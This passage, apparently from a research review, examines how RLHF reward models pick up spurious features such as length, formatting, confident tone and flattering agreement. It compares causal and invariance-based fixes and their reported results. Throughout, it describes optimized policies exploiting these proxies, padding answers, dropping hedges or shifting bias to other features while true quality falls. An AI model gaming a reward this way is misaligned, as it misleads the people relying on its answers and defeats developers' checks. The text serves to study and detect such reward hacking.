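f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

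Developers can train on such pairs of answers if they can produce them. The paper mainly covers the case where they can't. It derives patterns that an invariant score must show in ordinary data, then adds a penalty for departing from them. The penalty ensures only partial invariance, because a score can show the right patterns and still depend on the feature.

The right pattern depends on the causal structure, as two invented cases show. In the first, a score should identify expert answers by their content, regardless of whether they use lists. Half the answers come from experts, who use lists in 80 percent of their answers, while other writers use them in 20 percent. A perfect score gives every expert answer 1 and every other answer 0, so it averages 0.8 for answers with lists and 0.2 for those without. A penalty on this difference would penalize a score that does not depend on lists. The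 correct penalty compares answers with and without lists within each group of writers, where a perfect score shows no difference.

Now suppose that readers cause the label by liking or disliking an answer. Half the answers have good content, and half go to generous readers, independently of the content. An answer contains lists exactly when its reader is generous. A reader likes an answer if its content is good or the reader is generous. A score that gives 1 for good content and 0 otherwise averages 0.5 both with and without lists, so comparing these overall averages is now correct. Among liked answers, it averages 0.5 with lists and 1 without, because readers who are not generous like only good content. The penalty that was correct for identifying experts would therefore count against the correct score here. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* warns that a method suited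 to one causal structure may fail in another, so the developer must know the structure before choosing the penalty.

### What is an environment in preference data?

*Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (2023) applies the idea of invariance across groups to training on human preferences. Preference data do not come with obvious groups, but developers could group them by rater, by topic or by the language model that wrote the answers. In the effort world, these choices would have very different results. The last column shows the slope obtained by comparing covariances, as for sites A and B:

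| Difference between environments | Fitted slopes | Slope from comparing covariances |
|---|---|---|
| Raters: some rate less consistently | 0.8 and 0.8 | None, since length varies equally |
| Raters: some dislike extra length more (−0.5 per unit) | 0.8 and 0.5 | None, since length varies equally |
| Topics: effort varies more on some | 0.8 and 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Source models: length varies more in some, regardless of effort | 0.8 and 0.3 | −0.2 |

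Comparing raters can reveal differences in taste, but not the effect of hidden effort, which is the same for all of them. Any taste they share will also look stable. If every group of raters likes a confident tone, a reward model that favors confidence passes the comparison, whether or not confident answers are more accurate. In a dialogue at the end of their paper, Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that people's labels often depend on what they see in much the same way across environments, which they give as a reason ordinary training predicts labels so well. For a reward model, invariance may therefore confirm which answers people choose without showing that those answers are good.

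Source models are more promising as environments because they can differ in wordiness for reasons unrelated to quality. But a newer model may write both longer and better answers, in which case the environments also differ in the hidden cause.

A developer without labeled groups might try to infer them from the data, and *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* cites earlier work on inferring environments. If the developer has the full text of the answers, this may reveal rare examples of long answers that are bad or short answers that are good. Inferring groups cannot help if the developer has only lengths and values from one source, because any rule for forming groups would produce the same groups in the effort world and the length world. The developer then needs another record, such as which model wrote each answer or what instructions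 it received. If the developer varies the instructions about length at random, the groups differ in length for a known reason, and comparing them amounts to an experiment.

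## Do causally trained reward models remove the mistake, and how would one know?

Comparing environments can show that a reward model relies on an unstable correlation, but the developer still needs a better reward model. Several groups have tried to train one that uses the features that make an answer good and ignores those that merely accompany good answers. Some add comparisons to the training data, some split the model's internal representation in two, and some try to recover the hidden factors behind a text in a way that is mathematically guaranteed. Each approach needs a person or a procedure to identify the spurious features, which predict people's choices without contributing to the goal.

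### Adding comparisons

RRM (robust reward model), which Tianqi Liu and colleagues published in 2025, changes only the training data. The developer pairs each prompt with answers to other prompts and labels the new pairs by the rule that an answer to a different prompt loses. A long, neatly formatted answer to the wrong question now counts as bad, so length and formatting predict the labels less well. As Lamparth and colleagues explain, the guarantee that this removes the influence of such features depends on the labeling rule and on the causal graph that the developer assumes.

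Suppose the longer answer wins 60 percent of 1,000 recorded comparisons. In 1,000 added comparisons, length is unrelated to the label, so the longer answer wins about half the time. Over all 2,000, it wins about 55 percent. A reward model that saw only length would reduce the longer answer's lead from 0.41 to 0.20 points of reward. But a model that reads the text can get every added comparison right by noticing which answer is off topic. It can still favor the longer of two on-topic answers, because none of the added pairs compares a relevant answer with a padded version of it.

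Sun and colleagues included RRM among the methods they compared with their own. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, a standard collection of comparisons:

| RewardBench category | Ordinary reward model | RRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.7% | 97.5% |
| Chat, hard | 48.8% | 49.7% |
| Safety | 75.3% | 83.3% |
| Reasoning | 94.0% | 86.2% |
| Overall | 82.9% | 82.5% |

RRM gained on safety and lost about as much on reasoning. Researchers may tune a rival method less carefully than their own, so this is weak evidence against RRM. It is also weak evidence about padding, because the answers in RewardBench do not come from a policy optimized against these reward models.

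A developer can test a feature more directly by editing answers. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, by Srivastava and colleagues, is an example of this approach. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, describe its method as data augmentation that separates quality from style. Given a rubric, or list of criteria for judging an answer, a developer could have a language model make an answer worse on one criterion, then label the original as the winner. The developer could also have the model change only the style, then label the pair as a tie.

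In the effort world, where hidden effort makes answers both longer and better, labeling an answer and its padded version as a tie would train the reward model to treat length as irrelevant. That prevents the reward for padding but is still wrong, because 2 extra units of length lower an answer's value by 0.4. If people labeled the same pairs and chose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, they would pick the padded version only 40 percent of the time, and the reward model could learn that padding is harmful. Labeling by rule takes less work because nobody has to read the pairs, but the reward model then learns whatever the rule's author believed.

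A language model can also write the list. In *CARMO* (Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues, 2024), a language model writes new criteria for each prompt, scores the answer on each criterion and adds up the weighted scores. In the paper's example, a student asks for an analysis of Napoleon's influence on modern Europe, and a policy that has learned to write lists returns a shallow outline. A criterion such as "depth of explanation" would lower the outline's score. The paper reports a 2.1 percent improvement on RewardBench for language models used as judges without further training.

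They also prove that for any fixed list of criteria, there is some true reward that no weighted sum of them predicts at all. They therefore argue for writing a new list for each prompt, but that list is also finite and can miss what matters in the same way. Their other theorem compares a reward model that uses only relevant criteria with one that also uses spurious ones. They define a criterion as spurious if it has almost no correlation with the true reward. Length in the effort world has a correlation of 0.55 with value, so it would count as relevant by this definition.

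### Splitting the representation in two

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, want a method that works without a list of spurious features, because developers can't foresee everything a policy might exploit. Their reward model, CausalRM, works as follows:

1. A language model reads the prompt and answer and turns them into a long list of numbers, the embedding.
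2. An encoder converts the embedding into two shorter lists, one for "causal" and one for "non-causal" factors. Both contain some random noise.
3. The reward is a weighted sum of the causal factors alone. Training fits it to people's choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, and a penalty limits how much information these factors can carry.
4. A decoder tries to reconstruct the embedding from both lists, so information that the reward doesn't need has to go into the non-causal factors.
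5. An adversary, a small additional network, tries to predict people's choices from the non-causal factors. The encoder receives the adversary's training signal with the sign reversed, so it learns to make this prediction fail.

The method therefore sorts features by whether they predict people's choices. In the effort world, raters usually prefer the longer of two answers to the same prompt. If the encoder placed length among the non-causal factors, the adversary would use it to predict the choices, and the reversed signal would push length out. The reward also becomes more accurate if it can use length, so both effects move length into the factors labeled causal. The penalty on information may work against this if the text also reveals effort in other ways, such as the number of sources the writer checked. Length would then add little to the prediction, and the encoder could drop it. The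 method can do without a list of spurious features only because it uses the raters' choices to determine which features count as causal.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on math problems and open-ended dialogue, and compared it with an ordinary reward model and two other methods. They also trained policies against the math reward models and checked the final answers:

| Math | Ordinary reward model | Better of the two other methods | CausalRM |
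|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out comparisons | 67.9% | 68.3% | 70.1% |
| Accuracy on comparisons from other collections | 83.0% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Correct final answers after reinforcement learning | 67.8% | 72.5% | 74.0% |
| Same, on problems from other collections | 83.1% | 88.5% | 89.6% |

The last two rows are the strongest evidence for the method, because they measure something close to the true goal in answers from an optimized policy. With the other reward models, the share of correct answers fell to varying degrees during training while the predicted reward rose, but with CausalRM the two moved together. In dialogue, another language model judged a policy trained with CausalRM better than one trained with the ordinary reward model in 54.8 percent of comparisons and worse in 12.1 percent.

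To examine length bias, Yang and colleagues sorted the preferred math answers in the test set into bins by length and calculated the average reward in each bin. For CausalRM, these averages had a standard deviation of only 0.03, while the other reward models clearly favored shorter answers. If all the preferred answers are correct solutions, a good score should be about the same in every bin. But the test didn't involve changing the length of any answer. In the effort world, longer answers are better on average, so a perfect score would rise with length across ordinary answers, but it would still fall when someone pads a particular answer. Similar averages across the bins therefore neither prove nor rule out a causal mistake.

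They also planted a misleading feature by putting "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80 percent of the preferred answers and 20 percent of the rejected ones in the training data. In the test data, they put it in front of 30 percent of all answers, regardless of which answer was better. On held-out dialogue comparisons, the ordinary reward model's accuracy fell from 70.6 to 59.2 percent, while CausalRM's fell only from 72.3 to 70.6 percent.

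Exactly one of the two answers has the phrase in 42 percent of test pairs. A model that always chose the answer with the phrase would be right in half of those pairs, and its overall accuracy would drop from 70.6 to about 62 percent. The ordinary model did slightly worse than that, so it apparently relied heavily on the phrase. CausalRM's success is harder to explain, because in training pairs where only one answer had the phrase, that answer was preferred 94 percent of the time. Sorting features by how well they predict choices should therefore have put the phrase among the causal factors. The noise or the limit on information may have kept the reward from using it. The method worked in this test, but its training objective does not guarantee that it will work for other spurious features.

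### Recovering hidden factors with a guarantee

Ng and colleagues ask when unlimited data would determine the good factors behind a text, which is a question of identification. They prove one theorem for developers who can name the unwanted feature and another for developers who can't.

A developer who can name the source of the mistake supplies a surrogate S for it, a recorded quantity such as length. The theorem covers two kinds of hidden factors, those that depend on S and those that are independent of it. It assumes that a text fully determines its hidden factors and that changing S noticeably changes the distribution of the dependent ones. Under these assumptions, unlimited data determine the independent factors up to a reversible transformation, which loses no information. Two different values of S can be enough. In practice, Ng and colleagues train a network to compress texts into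 two groups of numbers, with a penalty if the first group depends on S. They then train the reward model on the first group alone.

The guarantee concerns independence from S, which can differ from what the developer wants. In the effort world, length depends on effort, so the two are not independent. If S is the recorded length, effort counts as an unwanted factor under the theorem, and the reward model loses the main thing that makes answers good. If S were instead a random instruction to write more or less, and writers put in the same effort either way, effort would be independent of S. The method could then keep effort while discarding what the instruction changed, but this again requires an experiment.

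Ng and colleagues tested this version. With artificial data, the recovered factors matched the true ones well but imperfectly, with an average R² of 0.83, where 1 would be a perfect match. For text, they planted misleading features and varied how often these agreed with the correct label in the test data. The table gives each model's accuracy at its worst setting:

| Planted feature | Ordinary reward model | Their method | Random scores |
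|---|---|---|---|
| The phrase "Yes, you are right." | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| Shoe reviews that mention color when positive and size when negative | 31% | 60% | 49% |

The improvement is large, although 60 percent accuracy is still not very high. The researchers knew which feature they had planted and gave it to the method. They did not optimize a policy against the resulting reward models.

The theorem for unnamed features relies on several raters and assumes that each rater's score is a weighted sum of some of the hidden factors, that every rater uses all the good factors, and that no spurious factor influences every rater. The good factors are then the ones that all the raters share. If one rater responds to accuracy, clarity and length, and another to accuracy, clarity and lists, they share only accuracy and clarity. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that a spurious factor shared by all the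 raters would be indistinguishable from a good one.

Hiring more raters makes it less likely that they all share a bias. Suppose each rater independently has a 90 percent chance of being influenced by length. The chance that all of them are influenced is 35 percent with ten raters and 0.5 percent with fifty. But if each rater also has a 90 percent chance of checking the facts, the chance that all fifty check them is also 0.5 percent, so a rule that keeps only what all raters share will probably discard factual accuracy along with length.

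### Four outcomes with the same test scores

Most corrections to reward models target one known bias. A developer might measure how strongly the score rises with response length on a set of test examples, the audit distribution, and subtract that effect from the score. The correction looks successful on those examples because the developer calculated it from them. Lamparth and colleagues study what happens when a policy is then optimized against the corrected score. They use the term "reward bias substitution" for cases where the policy's reliance shifts from one spurious feature to another and the true reward does not improve.

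Their main theorem holds fixed the true reward, the proxy, the correction, the test data, the list of features and the strength of the KL penalty. It shows that there are four starting policies for which every score computed on the test data is identical, but the correction has a different outcome for each. The correction succeeds with the first policy, succeeds with a side effect on another spurious feature with the second, shifts the bias with the third, and overcorrects with the fourth.

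The proof uses a small example with three features, which we can call length, confidence and accuracy. The true reward is accuracy alone. The learned reward is the sum of all three, and the correction removes length from it. In the test data, the features are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. In the starting policy's answers, each feature also has mean 0 and variance 1, but length may correlate with the others. With β = 1, reinforcement learning raises the averages to

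average accuracy before the correction = 1 + correlation of length and accuracy

average accuracy after the correction = 1

Confidence follows the same formula, with its own correlation with length. In the third row of the table, the correlation of 0.1 stands for any small positive number:

| Correlation of length and confidence | Correlation of length and accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome of the correction |
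|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Shifted bias |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the first row, the starting policy's long answers tend to be inaccurate. Rewarding length had therefore held accuracy back, and removing that reward raises accuracy from 0.5 to 1. In the last row, long answers tend to be accurate, so rewarding length had happened to help, and removing that reward lowers accuracy from 1.5 to 1.

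The test data don't contain the starting policy's correlations, so no calculation on those data can distinguish the rows. This applies to ranking accuracy, win rates and the correlation between the learned and the true reward, even if the tester knows the true reward of every test answer. Ranking scores also don't measure the scale of the rewards, which a correction usually changes. Doubling every reward leaves all rankings the same but has the same effect on the policy as halving the KL penalty.

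Lamparth and colleagues do not discuss confidence bounds, but we can infer that the result extends to bounds computed on the same test data, because such a bound has the same distribution in all four cases. To be valid in the last row, a 95 percent lower bound on the change in true reward must be −0.5 or less in at least 95 percent of samples. It is then −0.5 or less equally often in the first row, where the true change is +0.5. More test data would not help, for the same reason that more recorded answers could not help distinguish the effort world from the length world. The argument does not cover uncertainty measured on the optimized policy's own answers, such as an ensemble's disagreement about them, because those answers depend on the starting policy.

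The theorem shows that such policies exist but not how common they are. It also counts any change in another spurious feature as a side effect, even a drop in overconfidence. And it requires test data that differ from the starting policy's answers. If the test answers come from the starting policy and the tester knows β, the tester can estimate the outcome by giving more weight to answers that the optimized policy would produce more often. This works only for small changes. If optimization moves a normally distributed feature by 3 standard deviations, 10,000 reweighted answers provide about as much information as one answer from the optimized policy.

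Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Ivison and colleagues that gives some reason for concern about real reward models. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest policy.

### Shorter answers with more confidence

To see whether a correction can shift a bias in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained a language model with 3 billion parameters against a strong public reward model and subtracted a length penalty from the reward:

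reward = reward model's score − λ · tokens/100

They used λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs each.

| | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that the model is more confident in a correct answer than in a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |

TriviaQA consists of factual questions that the model answers in its own words. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. Reinforcement learning without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the damage.

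Lamparth and colleagues' explanation is that a length penalty discourages hedging. At λ = 8, leaving out the roughly eight tokens of "I'm not certain, but I think" raises the score by 0.64 points. Reward models also tend to rate an answer without such hedges as more confident. This fits the rise in stated confidence, but the fall in accuracy is much larger and may have a separate cause. A policy penalized for length may also leave out steps that help it find the right answer. The experiment shows that a penalty on one feature can harm others, but it does not fully explain how.

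A penalty on length could unexpectedly encourage flattery. Eight models wrote 14,375 replies to people who had described a personal conflict and whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjustment for the model and the prompt. In the training experiment, however, the model's tendency to give in to the user did not change significantly.

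### Removing a correlation that the optimizer never uses

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published corrections on five reward models, using best-of-N sampling. One, by Huang and colleagues, fits a smooth curve of reward against length over many answers and subtracts it from the reward. On AlpacaEval, a collection of general instructions, this reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. This correlation was pooled across answers to all prompts.

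Best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt, and among those answers the correlation persisted. After the correction, the four newer reward models all favored shorter answers on AlpacaEval, and three of them had a larger length bias, regardless of direction, than before. On GSM8K math problems, all five models favored longer answers, and the four newer models' bias was larger than before.

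A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a reward model ignores length when it compares answers to the same prompt, but prompt B gets both longer answers and higher scores than prompt A:

| Prompt | Words | Reward before the correction | Reward after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1 | 0.2 |
| A | 200 | 1 | −0.6 |
| B | 300 | 3 | 0.6 |
| B | 400 | 3 | −0.2 |

Across all four answers, the reward rises by 0.8 points per 100 words. Subtracting this trend makes the pooled correlation exactly zero. But within each prompt, the shorter answer now scores 0.8 points higher, so the correction has created a bias toward shorter answers. A confidence interval for the pooled correlation would narrow around zero as the developer added more prompts of the same kind.

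Some of these biases affected the selected answers. On GSM8K, best-of-N accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one reward model. On AlpacaEval, the length-adjusted win rate fell in two cases and rose in two others. The other correction, by Fein and colleagues, improved the results for four of the five reward models. The standard deviation of 0.03 that Yang and colleagues report for CausalRM also pools answers to different problems, so it could hide preferences among answers to the same problem. Their results with trained policies do not have this weakness.

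Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these comes from the survey's own re-test. Twelve others showed an improvement in the policy's answers but did not report what happened to a stated list of other spurious features. The remaining 13 did not measure whether the optimized policy got better. None of the 30 measured the optimized policy's confidence, even though a length penalty is likely to affect it. Many of the corrections may have worked, but their published evidence cannot rule out that the bias shifted to another feature.

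### Testing the answers that the policy produces

A second theorem by Lamparth and colleagues shows that measurements on the policy-induced distributions are always enough to identify which of the four outcomes has occurred. The tester optimizes one policy against the original reward model and another against the corrected one, then compares the true reward and the other spurious features in their answers. The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, since the outcomes are defined by these changes, but developers can use it to decide what to measure.

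Confidence intervals are useful again here because the sample comes from the answers the developer wants to know about. In the example with length, confidence and accuracy, if a tester who knows the true reward sampled 1,000 answers from each policy, the estimated change in true reward would have a margin of error of about 0.09, small enough to distinguish a gain of 0.5 from a loss of 0.5.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend using best-of-N or a short run of reinforcement learning, with at least two starting policies of different origins. They also recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The result holds only for the features on the list. If a policy starts inventing citations and nobody counts them, the test will find no shifted bias. It would still detect a fall in the true reward but would classify the outcome as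 an overcorrection, and the developer might respond by weakening the correction.

A longer list also makes a false alarm more likely. If a tester checks 20 unchanged features, each with an independent 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent. Lamparth and colleagues accept more false alarms to miss fewer real shifts.

### Fresh labels as an experiment

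Most tasks have no formula for the true reward, so the tester has to ask people. Old comparisons aren't enough, because they contain no answers from the optimized policy. Having people label its new answers can show the effect of an intervention, since the optimizer has changed how the policy writes and the raters judge the result. To make the comparison fair, the tester can give the original and optimized policies the same prompts and hide which policy wrote each answer.

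In the effort world, these labels would expose a policy that pads its answers by 2 units and changes nothing else. But the labels measure the combined effect of everything the policy has changed. If the policy also raised effort by 0.5, its answers would be worth 2 · 0.5 − 0.2 · 2 = 0.6 points more than before. People would rightly prefer them, and the labels would not reveal the harm from padding. To detect that harm, the tester would need pairs of answers that differ only in padding.

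The number of labels needed depends on the size of the effect. If people choose the new policy's answers 40 percent of the time, about 200 comparisons give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference from 50 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. At three minutes per comparison, that is 10 hours of work. If they choose them 48 percent of the time, it takes about 4,900 comparisons, or 245 hours. The labels also go out of date, since further training produces a new policy that behaves differently.

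Using the labels to repair the reward model is harder than using them to detect the problem. Suppose the longer answer won 60 percent of 50,000 old comparisons, and the developer adds 1,000 new ones in which the longer, padded answer won 40 percent. The longer answer still wins 59.6 percent of all comparisons. A reward model that can recognize padding in the text, for example by its repetition, may learn from the new pairs to penalize it. A model whose only input is length will hardly change unless the developer gives the new pairs much more weight. Even a repaired model may have other flaws that the next round of optimization will exploit. Tien and colleagues' robots still performed poorly after 50 rounds of new comparisons.

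Fresh labels also fail when the raters share the bias. Suppose a policy's answers have become more confident and less accurate, which makes them worth 0.4 points less, but the raters unknowingly add 0.6 points for the confident tone. They will prefer the new answers 55 percent of the time. With 10,000 comparisons, the 95 percent interval runs from 54 to 56 percent, so even the lower bound is above 50 percent although the new policy is worse. The experiment correctly measures the policy's effect on the raters' choices, but those choices are also a proxy for the goal. The shared bias would not make the reward model less certain either, as Sun and colleagues found when they reversed most of their labels.

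A bias that only some raters have is easier to find. Lamparth and colleagues describe how Findeis and colleagues compared two collections of preferences. Where the rule "prefer the neutral answer to the informative one" applied, it matched 58.0 percent of people's choices in one collection and 40.8 percent in the other. A developer who sees such a difference knows the result depends on who rates the answers, but still has to decide which group is right. Expertise does not always settle the question. In another study they cite, three psychiatrists rated the same answers with the same rubric, and their agreement was between 0.09 and 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The study used interviews to trace the differences to incompatible clinical frameworks. Hiring more psychiatrists from one school would narrow the confidence interval around that school's judgment.

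When testers can check a task's answers independently, they do not have to rely on raters' impressions. Testers found the fall in accuracy from 0.56 to 0.41 because TriviaQA has an answer key. Raters who did not know the answers and judged by tone might have preferred the more confident policy.
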